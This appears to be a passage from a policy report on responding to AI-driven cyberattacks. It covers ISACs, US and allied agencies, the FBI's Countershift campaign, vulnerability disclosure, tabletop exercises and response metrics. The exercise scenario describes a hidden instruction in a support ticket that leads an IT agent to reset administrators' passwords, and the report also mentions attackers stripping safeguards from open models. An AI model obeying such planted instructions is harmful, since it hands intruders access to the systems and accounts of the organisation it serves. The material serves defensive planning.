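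The Multi-State ISAC's members are among the organisations with the fewest staff. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five people working on security, and that they have had to do more for themselves since federal support for the group changed. In the pilot, the Center for Internet Security, the group's parent organisation, will test whether OpenAI's models can help such governments find weaknesses and decide which to fix first.

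In July 2025 the White House proposed a separate centre for AI threats, the AI-ISAC. The case for it is that a flaw in a widely used model affects hospitals, banks and water utilities at the same time, while each sector's ISAC sees only some of the victims. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing groups instead, which members already trust. That argument is strong for an AI-driven intrusion, because a utility needs to know which gateway the attackers are using and has little use for the name of their model. The case for a central body is stronger when a model is compromised, because the key evidence comes from AI developers, who don't belong to the water sector's ISAC.

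The AI-ISAC doesn't appear to have opened. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA described it as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not give a completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

Other bodies have taken on parts of its job. In July the administration set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share details of software flaws that advanced models have found (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group should help with patching, but the announcement doesn't mention reports of hijacked assistants. An industry alliance that includes the chipmaker NVIDIA has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats involving agents (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*,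 2026). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a new AI threat fusion centre.

An operator can't wait for reporting arrangements to be settled. It should join its sector's ISAC and find out now whether the ISAC accepts prompts and model details. It should also send any information about the model itself to the supplier and CISA.

### Giving information and getting little back

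Companies have long complained that they report attacks and hear nothing back. Some of the reasons are understandable. CISA has to check a report and remove the victim's identity before passing it on, other victims may have limited how their information can be shared, and police may want to keep an investigation quiet. But when an attack takes only three hours, a warning that takes two weeks to arrive is of little use.

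Officials also lost a forum for talking to industry in 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) closed its main advisory council for critical infrastructure. The council's rules had let companies and officials talk in private. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, urged DHS to launch the replacement, called ANCHOR, and to explain how its protections compare with the council's. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that in September CISA was still setting up a new structure. The agency also had hundreds of posts to fill, which probably slowed its replies.

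The incentives also discourage reporting. Suppose the benefits agency spends six hours writing up its incident, and 30 other agencies use the same assistant. If the warning saves three of them from the same attack, it prevents three shutdowns like the agency's own, which lasted seven working days. The agency gains nothing unless someone else's warning helps it later. A busy manager may reasonably decide to skip the report, and if most managers do so, there will be few warnings. In November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

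Events in autumn 2026 are some evidence against the complaint. The FBI's December notice gave operators 102 internet addresses and described attackers' behaviour, and federal agencies could hardly have compiled it without victims' evidence. Suppliers have sometimes shared less. Anthropic published no indicators with its 2025 report, and Salesloft's first notice to Drift customers didn't mention the stolen tokens.

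Operators have a stronger claim to a reply in Europe than in the United States. Under NIS2, the national authority should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the operator asks, advice on what to do. CISA lists many things it may do with a report but sets no deadline for replying. An American operator will probably learn more if it asks a narrow question, such as "Has anyone else seen this sentence, and on which model release?", and names someone who will call for the answer the next morning.

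## What national security and cyber agencies do

US agencies offer operators under attack information about the attacker, expert advice and sometimes a visiting team. They can also act against the attacker in ways that would be illegal for the victim. No US agency will take over a private network and repair it, and the FBI's flyer *Cyber Threat Response* refers victims to private response firms for that work. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, told a Senate committee on 19 November that the agency is "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system", as Matishak reported in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (2026). That comparison overstates the help available, because firefighters put out the fire themselves.

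### Whom to call in the United States

A 2016 presidential directive divides the federal response to a significant incident among agencies. The FBI investigates, collects evidence, tries to disrupt the attackers and looks for their other targets. CISA helps the victim find the weakness and limit the damage. Either agency should pass a report on to the other, but a utility under attack would do better to call both.

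| Body | What it can do for an operator | Limit in private networks |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Warnings, technical advice and help in finding an intruder; binding directives for federal civilian agencies | Needs the owner's invitation. It can subpoena records to learn who owns a vulnerable system, in order to warn the owner |
| FBI | Investigation, warnings to victims, seizure of attackers' servers and money | Needs the owner's consent or legal authority such as a warrant |
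| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence on foreign attackers, services for defence contractors, and advice on securing AI from its AI Security Center | Can give orders about national security systems, not about private ones |
| Cyber Command | Defence of military networks and operations against attackers abroad | Helps civilians only after a request through another agency and Pentagon approval |
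| Sector agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water | Knowledge of the sector's equipment and people | Varies by sector |
| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Guidance, and tests of advanced models | Can't compel anyone, and sends no responders |

A court can authorize the FBI to access private computers without the owner's consent. In April 2021, a judge allowed it to delete programs that attackers had installed on hundreds of American email servers to keep their access. The FBI didn't patch the servers or look for other malicious software, so the owners still had to do both.

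Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who used to work on cyber policy at the Defense Department, told McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that defending all US networks is "explicitly not the mission" of the country's cyber forces. According to Lawfare's *The Hybrid Benefits of the National Guard*, the process for military help is designed for catastrophes, which leaves out serious incidents such as those in Colorado, Baltimore and Atlanta. Military teams would also be barred from using many of their tools in civilian work. A town has a better chance of getting help from its state's National Guard, which the governor can send without asking the Pentagon. Minnesota's governor did so after an attack on St Paul in July 2025.

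The sector agencies' powers are uneven. After the Colonial shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding security directives to pipeline companies. In 2023, the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to inspections of public water systems, but withdrew the plan after states and water associations sued. AI companies have no sector agency. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a proposal to create an AI sector, with CISA in charge.

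With so many agencies, coordination can fail. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the government needs to manage even smaller attacks better and proposed a single operations centre built on JCDC. Until something like that exists, the utility should keep a printed list of contacts and questions to ask them. The contacts should include its response firm, the nearest FBI field office, CISA's 24-hour line and its ISAC. The FBI may know whether the attackers have hit other utilities, and whether blocking an address would disrupt a planned operation. CISA may know how another victim got the same intruder out.

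### The FBI's strategy and Countershift

The FBI published a new cyber strategy on 9 September 2026, in which it promises to send specialists within hours of a significant incident and to warn organisations about compromises they may not have noticed. It also plans to have a coordinator for industrial control systems in every field office. A water utility would benefit most from these coordinators, because an investigator who knows only office networks may not realise that disconnecting a controller could stop chlorine dosing. The strategy sets no date for filling the posts.

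The FBI also wants to automate its warnings, so that they take minutes instead of days. Phone calls would be too slow for a campaign like Storm-0940's, which tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations and completed some intrusions in under three hours. If all the organisations had been American, each of the FBI's 55 field offices would have had to call about 41 of them, which would take about four days at ten calls a day.

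Much of this isn't new. CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* found that the strategy largely reflects what the bureau already does.

On 30 November the FBI followed the strategy with Countershift, a 90-day campaign that runs until 1 March 2027. All 55 field offices are taking part (the strategy counts 56), with expertise from CISA and the NSA. Any organisation can join, from the largest companies to county governments and family businesses, according to Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*. Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, gives more detail on the first three of the campaign's six themes:

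| Theme | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| Defend at machine speed | Decide in advance who may act and which protections work automatically |
| Secure machine identities | Know what each program's key can reach and how to cancel it |
| Secure the software you trust | Vet each new version first, and have a fast way to undo it if it turns out to be malicious |
| Secure and harness AI | Put security controls on AI systems |
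| Verify who gets access | Catch impostors who pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers |
| Operate through disruption | Prepare ways to keep working during an attack |

Critics doubt that the campaign will change much. *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) collects reactions from the security industry. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said that such campaigns tend to "preach to the choir" and achieve very little. He found the advice solid and thought the FBI's involvement might help it reach more people, but he wanted money for towns that can't afford to follow it. Keenan Skelly, a former White House adviser, pointed out that none of the six themes is new. She also objected to the third, because a hospital administrator can't analyse a software update to see whether it is safe. Doc McConnell, formerly of CISA, complained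 that the FBI tells organisations to use AI "responsibly" without saying what that means.

The FBI would probably agree that the advice is old. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in its cyber division, told CyberScoop in September that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months. The bureau justifies the Countershift campaign more as a way to meet businesses before they are attacked, since most meet their local FBI office only afterwards.

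This addresses the complaint about novelty but not the one about reach, because the organisations that sign up will mostly be those that already pay attention. A field office could do more by phoning every small water utility in its area than by waiting for them to join. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress to fund local utilities, small businesses and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

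A small utility can still benefit from Countershift by March. It could ask its field office for a named contact and the name of the industrial coordinator, if there is one, and then work on the first theme, which requires only a meeting.

### Federal guidance on AI incidents

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to build AI into existing incident-response guidance for public and private organisations. It gave the task to NIST, including CAISI. Raunak and Cihon told the May 2026 workshop that the task covers standards, response frameworks, good practice and equipment for response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" of portable tools that responders take to a victim. The plan also called for CISA to add AI to its federal playbook.

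More than 16 months later, the 2021 version of the playbook is still the current one. In May, NIST's two workstreams were still only planned. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, which is what the benefits agency needs. The other would cover misuse and malfunction, especially where they threaten national security or public safety. In November, NIST still listed the update of its main incident-response guide as future work, and its taxonomy of attacks on AI and its *Cyber AI Profile* are still drafts. The ten key practices for training powerful agents are further along, but they do little to help an agency that rents an assistant.

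Progress has therefore been slow, and most of it has been in defining the problem. That is partly reasonable, because a standard built on a poor definition would be hard to correct. But the procedures were not yet in place when the attacks of autumn 2026 happened.

Much remains to be worked out, including what responders should carry in a fly-away kit. An ordinary kit holds laptops, network sensors and equipment for copying disks. A kit for a compromised AI system would also need enough storage to copy the weights and a computer that can run an open model offline, in case a commercial model will not analyse the evidence. Even this kit would be of little use for the benefits assistant, because the model and some of the logs are on the supplier's servers. A contract that obliges the supplier to hand over its records would help responders more.

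Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 also directs the agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways to evaluate advanced AI quickly, and to strengthen government networks, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Operators will have no standards to follow under the order until the agencies publish them.

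### Britain, Canada and Japan

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It publishes advice, warns organisations about signs of compromise and coordinates the response to the most serious incidents. It isn't a regulator, so it can't order a water company to patch a gateway. Regulators such as the Drinking Water Inspectorate have that power. Most victims hire a commercial response firm, and the NCSC keeps a list of firms it has vetted.

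Canada's Cyber Centre also belongs to a signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. Under Canadian law, the agency may work inside the network of a private company that runs important infrastructure only if the owner asks in writing, the defence minister authorises the work, and an independent commissioner approves the authorisation. A Canadian utility could draft the request now and have its lawyers check it, which would save hours during an attack.

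A Japanese law passed in May 2025, which takes effect in stages up to 2027, lets the government analyse some data about communications that cross Japan's borders. The police, and the military in the gravest cases, may break into attackers' servers and disable them, even abroad, but an independent commission must normally approve this first. Operators of essential infrastructure must report incidents to the government.

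Japan's "active cyber defence" is closer to the American system than it sounds. The FBI, with a court order, can also disable attackers' tools remotely, and Cyber Command operates abroad. Japan's main innovation is to put data collection, server disruption and oversight into one law.

These powers do little to help a utility during a three-hour intrusion, because officials first have to find the server and get approval. An agentic framework can also restart elsewhere as soon as they disable it. The powers are more useful against a campaign that lasts for weeks, especially if the server holds a list of victims whom the authorities can warn. In all four countries, operators still have to contain the intruder themselves.

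### What AI companies contribute

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask it to do. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts and warned the targeted organisations. No government agency could have done this as quickly, because the evidence was in Anthropic's logs.

Companies also publish threat reports. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google's threat analysts compared statistics on software flaws and found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit them. Reports like this help operators set priorities, but they come out after the events they describe, and the company chooses what to include.

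Early access to strong models may be the most valuable contribution, because it lets defenders find flaws before attackers have equally good tools. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to send defenders prioritised warnings and fixes (S&P Global, 2026). Experts thought the government had oversold it but expected some help in deciding what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). In October OpenAI published a five-stage plan, based on the PHP emergency, for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

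The value of early access depends on how long defenders keep their lead. If they get a model two months before its release, and an open model matches it four months after release, they have six months to find and fix the flaws it can reveal. A small utility benefits only if its software vendors issue patches and the utility installs them in that time.

Closing accounts works less well because attackers can open new ones. If a company takes three days to notice an abusive account and the attacker can open another in an hour, the attacker loses about 1 per cent of the available time. If a new account requires identity checks that take two weeks to defeat, the loss rises to about 82 per cent. Strict checks on access to the most capable models therefore disrupt attackers far more than fast closures alone.

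Resold access weakens those checks. A reseller may send many customers' requests through the same accounts, so the company can't easily tell a student from an intruder, and whoever passed the identity check isn't the attacker. When the company closes one account, the reseller moves its customers to another. An attacker can also divide the work between several companies' models, so that each company sees only a few harmless-looking requests. It would help if companies shared signs of abuse with each other.

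An attacker can run an open model on their own computers without an account. The model's developer sees no logs, and the attacker can remove its safeguards with further training. AI companies can therefore delay attackers' use of the best models, perhaps by four to six months according to the NCSC's estimate, but they can't prevent attacks that use models already available to download.

### Has CISA lost too much to help?

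Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of CISA's staff, have left since January 2025. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to study the effects, as Greig reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). Industry leaders and local officials had told one senator about "reduced responsiveness and support". James Lewis, who helped design earlier US cyber policy, told McKay that the agency no longer functions.

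The budget figures are less certain. McKay reports that the administration asked for a $495 million cut and Congress cut about $300 million. The proposal for 2027 is $386 million below the 2025 level by one count, but the Democrats' letter puts the proposed cut at more than $700 million, probably because the two counts start from different baselines.

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, acknowledged the shortage in June, saying that CISA was "about half-staffed" and promising to refill about 600 jobs. In September some 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). If CISA had about 3,000 people before the cuts, 600 recruits would bring it back to roughly 87 per cent of its old size, though with less experienced staff. But the proposed 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, which would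 more than undo the hiring.

LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, promised the Senate an analysis of the agency's gaps but said that more money doesn't necessarily bring more security. That is true of some spending, but it is less convincing for visits to small utilities, which require staff. DiMolfetta reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (2026) that two senators planned to delay LoSapio's confirmation, so he may not take over soon. CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025.

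CISA's record this year doesn't fit Lewis's verdict. It issued the new patching directive in June, urged everyone to install the PHP fixes on the day they came out, and published its alert on agentic frameworks in November. That alert came 17 days after the FBI's first, but the delay could have many causes. The staff losses show in CISA's help for individual operators, which takes many more people than writing general guidance. In August, for example, it ended six free assessments.

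The cuts have therefore almost certainly reduced direct help to operators, but their effect on CISA's warnings is much less clear. Nobody has published figures comparing how fast CISA answered victims before and after the cuts. The complaints are evidence, but they come from people who want the funding restored. Attacks also rose over the same period, which would have stretched the workforce even without the cuts.

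CISA may also be losing influence. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussion of the administration's AI task force, and that experts feared the group would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. CISA has also begun a yearlong review of its services, so what it offers could change again. An operator should phone its regional CISA office now, ask what help it could expect in the first 24 hours, and write the answer into its playbook. If CISA would only give advice by phone, the operator should budget for a response firm.

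### Will intelligence agencies disclose the flaws that AI finds?

The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. A software flaw that nobody else knows about can help it break in, but every American organisation using that software stays exposed until the maker fixes the flaw. US agencies decide together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for their own use. According to *On VEP*, the government first acknowledged the process in 2014, after a serious flaw called Heartbleed became public. It published the process's charter in November 2017. *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) welcomed the publication as a break with secrecy.

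The agencies do disclose some important flaws. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had reported a critical flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft. According to Loomis and Scott (2021), in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, the flaw could have let attackers read encrypted web traffic and pass off malicious software as Microsoft's own. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. But outsiders can't check that figure, and it doesn't show how dangerous the other 9 per cent were or whether the agency had used the disclosed flaws before reporting them. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, concluded that the review process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust.

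AI changes the calculation because a secret flaw is valuable only while it stays secret. Suppose an agency keeps 20 flaws, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being found by someone else within a year. Others will find about one. If AI raises the chance to 50 per cent, they will find about ten, and some of the finders will be attackers. The agency would lose half its stock, and the public would face ten times the risk. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects faster discovery to reduce the number of flaws available to governments. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming surge in flaws demands a new process.

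Those changes could favour disclosure, because an agency whose models find hundreds of flaws can disclose most of them and still have enough to use. But an agency with the strongest models may be the only one able to find certain flaws for a few months, and fear of losing them could tempt it to use them quickly and report them late.

The timetable for reviewing secret flaws is the weakest part of the system. Under the 2017 charter, agencies reconsider each year whether to keep a flaw secret. If open models catch up within six months, a flaw that only the strongest model can find in January may be within reach of ordinary criminals by July. Its next review wouldn't be due until the following January. The reforms critics want include shorter retention, more frequent reviews and seats for the private sector, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. A review every three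 months would fit the pace of AI much better.

The same question arises in Britain and Canada, where the cyber agencies are part of intelligence services. In the United States, CISA is separate from the NSA, which gives a company some reason to report flaws to CISA first. The charter also exempts flaws that researchers or incident responders find and intend to disclose quickly. An operator whose own AI tools discover a flaw can tell the software's maker directly, before or at the same time as the government, so the maker can start work on a patch whatever the agencies decide.

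## Exercising the playbook and judging whether it works

An operator with good contacts, approval rules and restore steps in its playbook may still not know whether they work. The cheapest way to start finding out is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined incident step by step.

### CISA's two AI exercises

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident on 13 June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA brought together more than 50 experts from federal agencies and companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, who spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. The second exercise, that September, simulated an incident in financial services. Scale AI hosted it in San Francisco and reported that more than 90 experts attended. About 150 participants across the two events gave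 CISA feedback.

CISA used feedback from the exercises to write its collaboration playbook. The June exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at AI companies, and the companies work out whom to call in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants tried out a draft in September, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The finished playbook's contact address and reporting checklist probably came partly from those discussions, but CISA's public accounts don't list what it changed as a result. CISA has posted the first scenario, so other organisations can reuse it.

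A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who approves a shutdown. But participants say "we revoke the agent's key" without doing it, so they don't learn how long a shutdown takes, whether the backup loads or whether the duty manager answers the phone at night. Most of the named participants also came from AI companies, security suppliers and large federal agencies, which are likely to be better prepared than a town with one IT employee.

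### Exercises since 2024

CISA doesn't appear to have held a third exercise in that series. It also runs Cyber Storm, a much larger national exercise held every two years. The 2024 edition involved over 2,200 people from 300 organisations in three days of live play, according to CISA. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* reports that CISA planned the next one for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants and AI risks among the threats. The announcement's only evidence of benefit is praise from past participants. One state official said the exercise had improved the agency's posture tenfold, but didn't say what was measured.

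Other exercises in 2026 used AI more directly:

- In April, 14 industry executives met at the Pentagon for half a day to discuss using AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).
- In July, members of two House committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations played Beijing, as CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes. The lawmakers weighed responses to simulated attacks on US infrastructure, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.
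- Also in July, more than 1,000 people from the military, government, industry and 23 partner nations practised defending infrastructure in a two-week hands-on exercise, according to Ramirez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Cyber Shield 2026 Validates Guard Cyber Readiness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*. (It has no connection with Britain's Cyber Shield project.)
- In November, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia added AI agents to its training for offensive operations, according to Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*.

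None of these seems to have had an ordinary agency rehearse losing its own AI agent, so an agency that wants to practise this will have to write its own exercise.

### A three-hour exercise

In this scenario, an AI-driven intrusion reaches the benefits agency's IT support agent, which can reset passwords. For the exercise, the agency needs the agent's owner, a security analyst, the head of a payments team, a lawyer and someone from the helpdesk. One person runs the session and another writes down times and answers. Participants shouldn't know beforehand that the agent is involved.

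After ten minutes of introduction, the person in charge reads out the new information at these points:

| Minute | New information | Decision it forces | Answer that shows a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At 2.10 on a Tuesday morning, an office computer tries 50 accounts in a minute. Security software isolates it | Is this an incident, and who leads? | Two people claim the lead, or everyone waits until 9.00 |
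| 25 | The support agent has reset nine passwords in four minutes, including two administrators'. No employee asked it to | Stop the agent, limit it or watch it? | "It has permission to do that" |
| 45 | Staff have switched the agent off, but someone is still resetting passwords through its account | Which keys to cancel, and at which services? | Nobody has a list of the agent's keys |
| 65 | A support ticket contains a hidden instruction to the agent. The gateway's log also has an unexplained outside connection | Who looks for the network intruder while others deal with the agent? | The team deletes the ticket and closes the case |
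| 85 | At 7.30, 140 employees can't log in. Emergency payments are due at noon | Who gets a new password first, and how does the helpdesk check identities? | "The helpdesk will sort it out" |
| 105 | The supplier deletes the agent's logs after 30 days. The first odd reset was 29 days ago | Who asks the supplier to keep the logs, and whom else must the agency tell? | Nobody has the supplier's emergency number |
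| 125 | The newest known-good version of the agent is 14 days old | Which version to restore, and what test must it pass? | "The latest one" |

The last answer is wrong because the intruder may already have been there when staff saved that copy. Staff need either a copy more than 29 days old, which they should still check, or a rebuild from scratch.

The payments question should lead participants to calculate how long the resets will take. If a reset with an identity check takes six minutes, 140 resets take 14 hours of work. Four helpdesk staff would finish at 11.00, an hour before the payments are due. The person running the session can then announce that two of the four are locked out themselves. The remaining two would finish at 14.30, so the payments team's resets have to come first.

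If the benefits agency is a federal civilian body, the lawyer should also notice that the one-hour reporting period probably began around 2.25, when the security centre identified the incident. A group that starts counting at 7.30, when employees begin to complain, has already missed the deadline.

Two rules make it harder for participants to bluff. Anyone who proposes a phone call has to find the number and dial it, then tell the person who answers that this is an exercise before going further. At minute 45, whoever has answered the most questions leaves the room, because that person may be on holiday during a real attack. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue for military-style training. Through exercises, they found that their own documented reporting process left out people who were needed, inside and outside the organisation. They also suggest checking that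 the list for calling in staff is up to date.

Play ends after two hours and 25 minutes. The group uses the remaining 35 minutes to write down each gap, who will close it and by when.

Over the following month, staff should try out the most important answers. They can cancel a practice key, restore the agent on an isolated machine and phone the duty manager at 2 a.m. Suppose the group said that cancelling the agent's key takes five minutes, but the test takes 50 because three services accept the key and only the supplier can change one of them. The playbook should then list 50 minutes.

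Kathy Hsu recommends the same order, discussion first and practical tests afterwards, in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026). She wants participants to agree beforehand on what counts as success, since one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects containment. She also points out that a closed repair ticket proves only that someone did the work, so staff have to repeat the failed test to find out whether the repair succeeded.

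### Measures, and how people can game them

Five measures help to show whether a playbook works in practice. People can make each one look better without improving the response, especially if their bonuses or budgets depend on the result.

| Measure | What to count | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to contain | Minutes from the attack's first log entry until a test confirms that the intruder has lost access | Start the clock when an analyst opens the alert, or stop it when someone disables the account | Take both times from logs |
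| AI systems with a named owner | Systems whose owner or deputy answers a call, as a share of all AI systems | Leave systems off the list, or put one executive's name on all of them | Compare the list with invoices and network traffic, and phone ten owners at random |
| Restores performed | Systems that staff restored from a known-good version in the past six months and that then passed their tests | Restore the easiest system, or count a completed backup as a restore | Choose the system by lot |
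| Wrongful automatic isolations | Machines that software isolated without an attack, and the working hours lost | Switch the rule off, or relabel mistakes as precautions | Have someone outside the team review a sample |
| Hours of service by hand | Hours in which staff deliver the promised minimum without the AI | Choose a quiet day, bring in extra people or ignore the backlog | Choose the day by lot and count finished work |

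Average and median containment times can hide a slow response to a serious intrusion. If a team contains nine minor alerts in two minutes each and a serious intrusion in 190 minutes, its average is about 21 minutes and its median is two. The operator should report the slowest case alongside either figure.

Containment time and the number of wrongful isolations are best judged together, because a team can improve one at the expense of the other. For example, software that never isolates any machine has no wrongful isolations. A team can plant harmless test intrusions to check whether a low number of mistakes comes from good rules or from rules that no longer trigger isolation.

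The share of systems with an owner depends heavily on the definition, as a federal audit of a similar inventory shows. In *Internet of Things* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked whether 22 civilian agencies had listed their networked devices, two years after the deadline for the first lists. Fifteen had an inventory, 11 were keeping it up to date, and ten had recorded all the required details for each device. Only seven had done all three. The success rate could therefore be reported as 68 per cent, counting every agency with an inventory, or 32 per cent, counting only those that had done all three. AI systems are probably harder to list than devices.

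Phoning a few owners at random is a strong check. If one owner in five can't be reached, there is an 89 per cent chance that ten random calls will include at least one who can't be reached.

Recording how many hours staff can run a service manually is of little use without also recording how much work they complete. The benefits agency's caseworkers could answer letters by hand for a month while the backlog grew every day, so the agency should also record the backlog and decide beforehand how large it may get.

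Another problem with repeating exercises is that people remember the answers. West and Gologorsky describe a hypothetical analyst who scores 50 per cent in four hours on the first day, and 75 per cent in three hours on a comparable task 24 days later. The analyst may have improved, or the second task may have been easier. An exercise is harder to pass from memory if it tests the same decisions but changes the system, the time of day and the people in the room.

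### Do playbooks reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have measured whether organisations with an AI incident playbook suffer less harm than those without one. A simple comparison wouldn't show whether the playbook reduced the harm, because organisations that rehearse their plans probably also have more staff and better backups.

The best measured evidence on response in general comes from two tests whose results CISA published in August 2026. Its red team, testers who act as attackers, used nearly identical methods at the same time against two infrastructure organisations, a water utility and a provider of government services. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the utility's staff took 2, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate the three computers the testers had got into, and later stopped an attempt to reach the plant's controls. The government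 services provider never noticed the attack.

Staff at the second organisation looked at alerts that the testers set off, but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). The organisation had thousands of false alarms, several security teams that couldn't see each other's work, and no written procedure for escalating a case. The utility's staff knew what normal activity looked like and had authority to act.

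The isolation times were measured. CISA's explanation for them is convincing, but it is expert judgement. The two organisations differed in several ways, so the tests can't show how much a written procedure would have helped by itself. They also don't show that fast isolation is enough, since the testers eventually took full control of both networks and reached cloud accounts at both organisations. At the utility, though, the quick response had forced them to switch to an "assume breach" test, in which testers start with access inside the network. The testers were also human, so the times may not hold against an automated framework that attacks many machines at once.

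An earlier no-notice exercise at a federal agency supports the same conclusion. CISA (2024) found that the agency collected and analysed its logs poorly, and that bureaucracy and decentralised teams hindered its defenders. Three organisations are a small sample, but in two of them confusion over who could act contributed to the failure, a problem that a playbook can fix at little expense.

Federal audits mostly measure whether agencies followed instructions. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than 75 per cent of civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The inspector general said CISA lacks the power to make agencies carry out its binding directives. The figure does not show how many break-ins followed, but it is a good reason not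 to assume that staff follow a published procedure.

The evidence on AI tools for defenders is even weaker. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating how well generative AI attacks or defends. Its 16 policy options include a rule-based or manual fallback for critical security work and human authorisation for consequential actions that AI starts. Both fit other agencies' advice, but GAO based its options on interviews, published literature and a meeting of experts, and didn't test whether the options reduce harm.

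No full official review of an autumn 2026 intrusion seems to be public yet. In October GAO was examining a summer hack of a Homeland Security information network, along with other incidents. *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the review expected it to criticise the department for telling Congress late. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to argue for stronger leadership from Congress in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), his testimony to two House subcommittees, which is one expert's informed opinion.

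Victims of the autumn attacks could add better evidence without naming themselves. For each incident, they could publish when the attack began, the first alert arrived, someone approved containment and the intruder lost access. They could also say whether staff had rehearsed the procedure they used.
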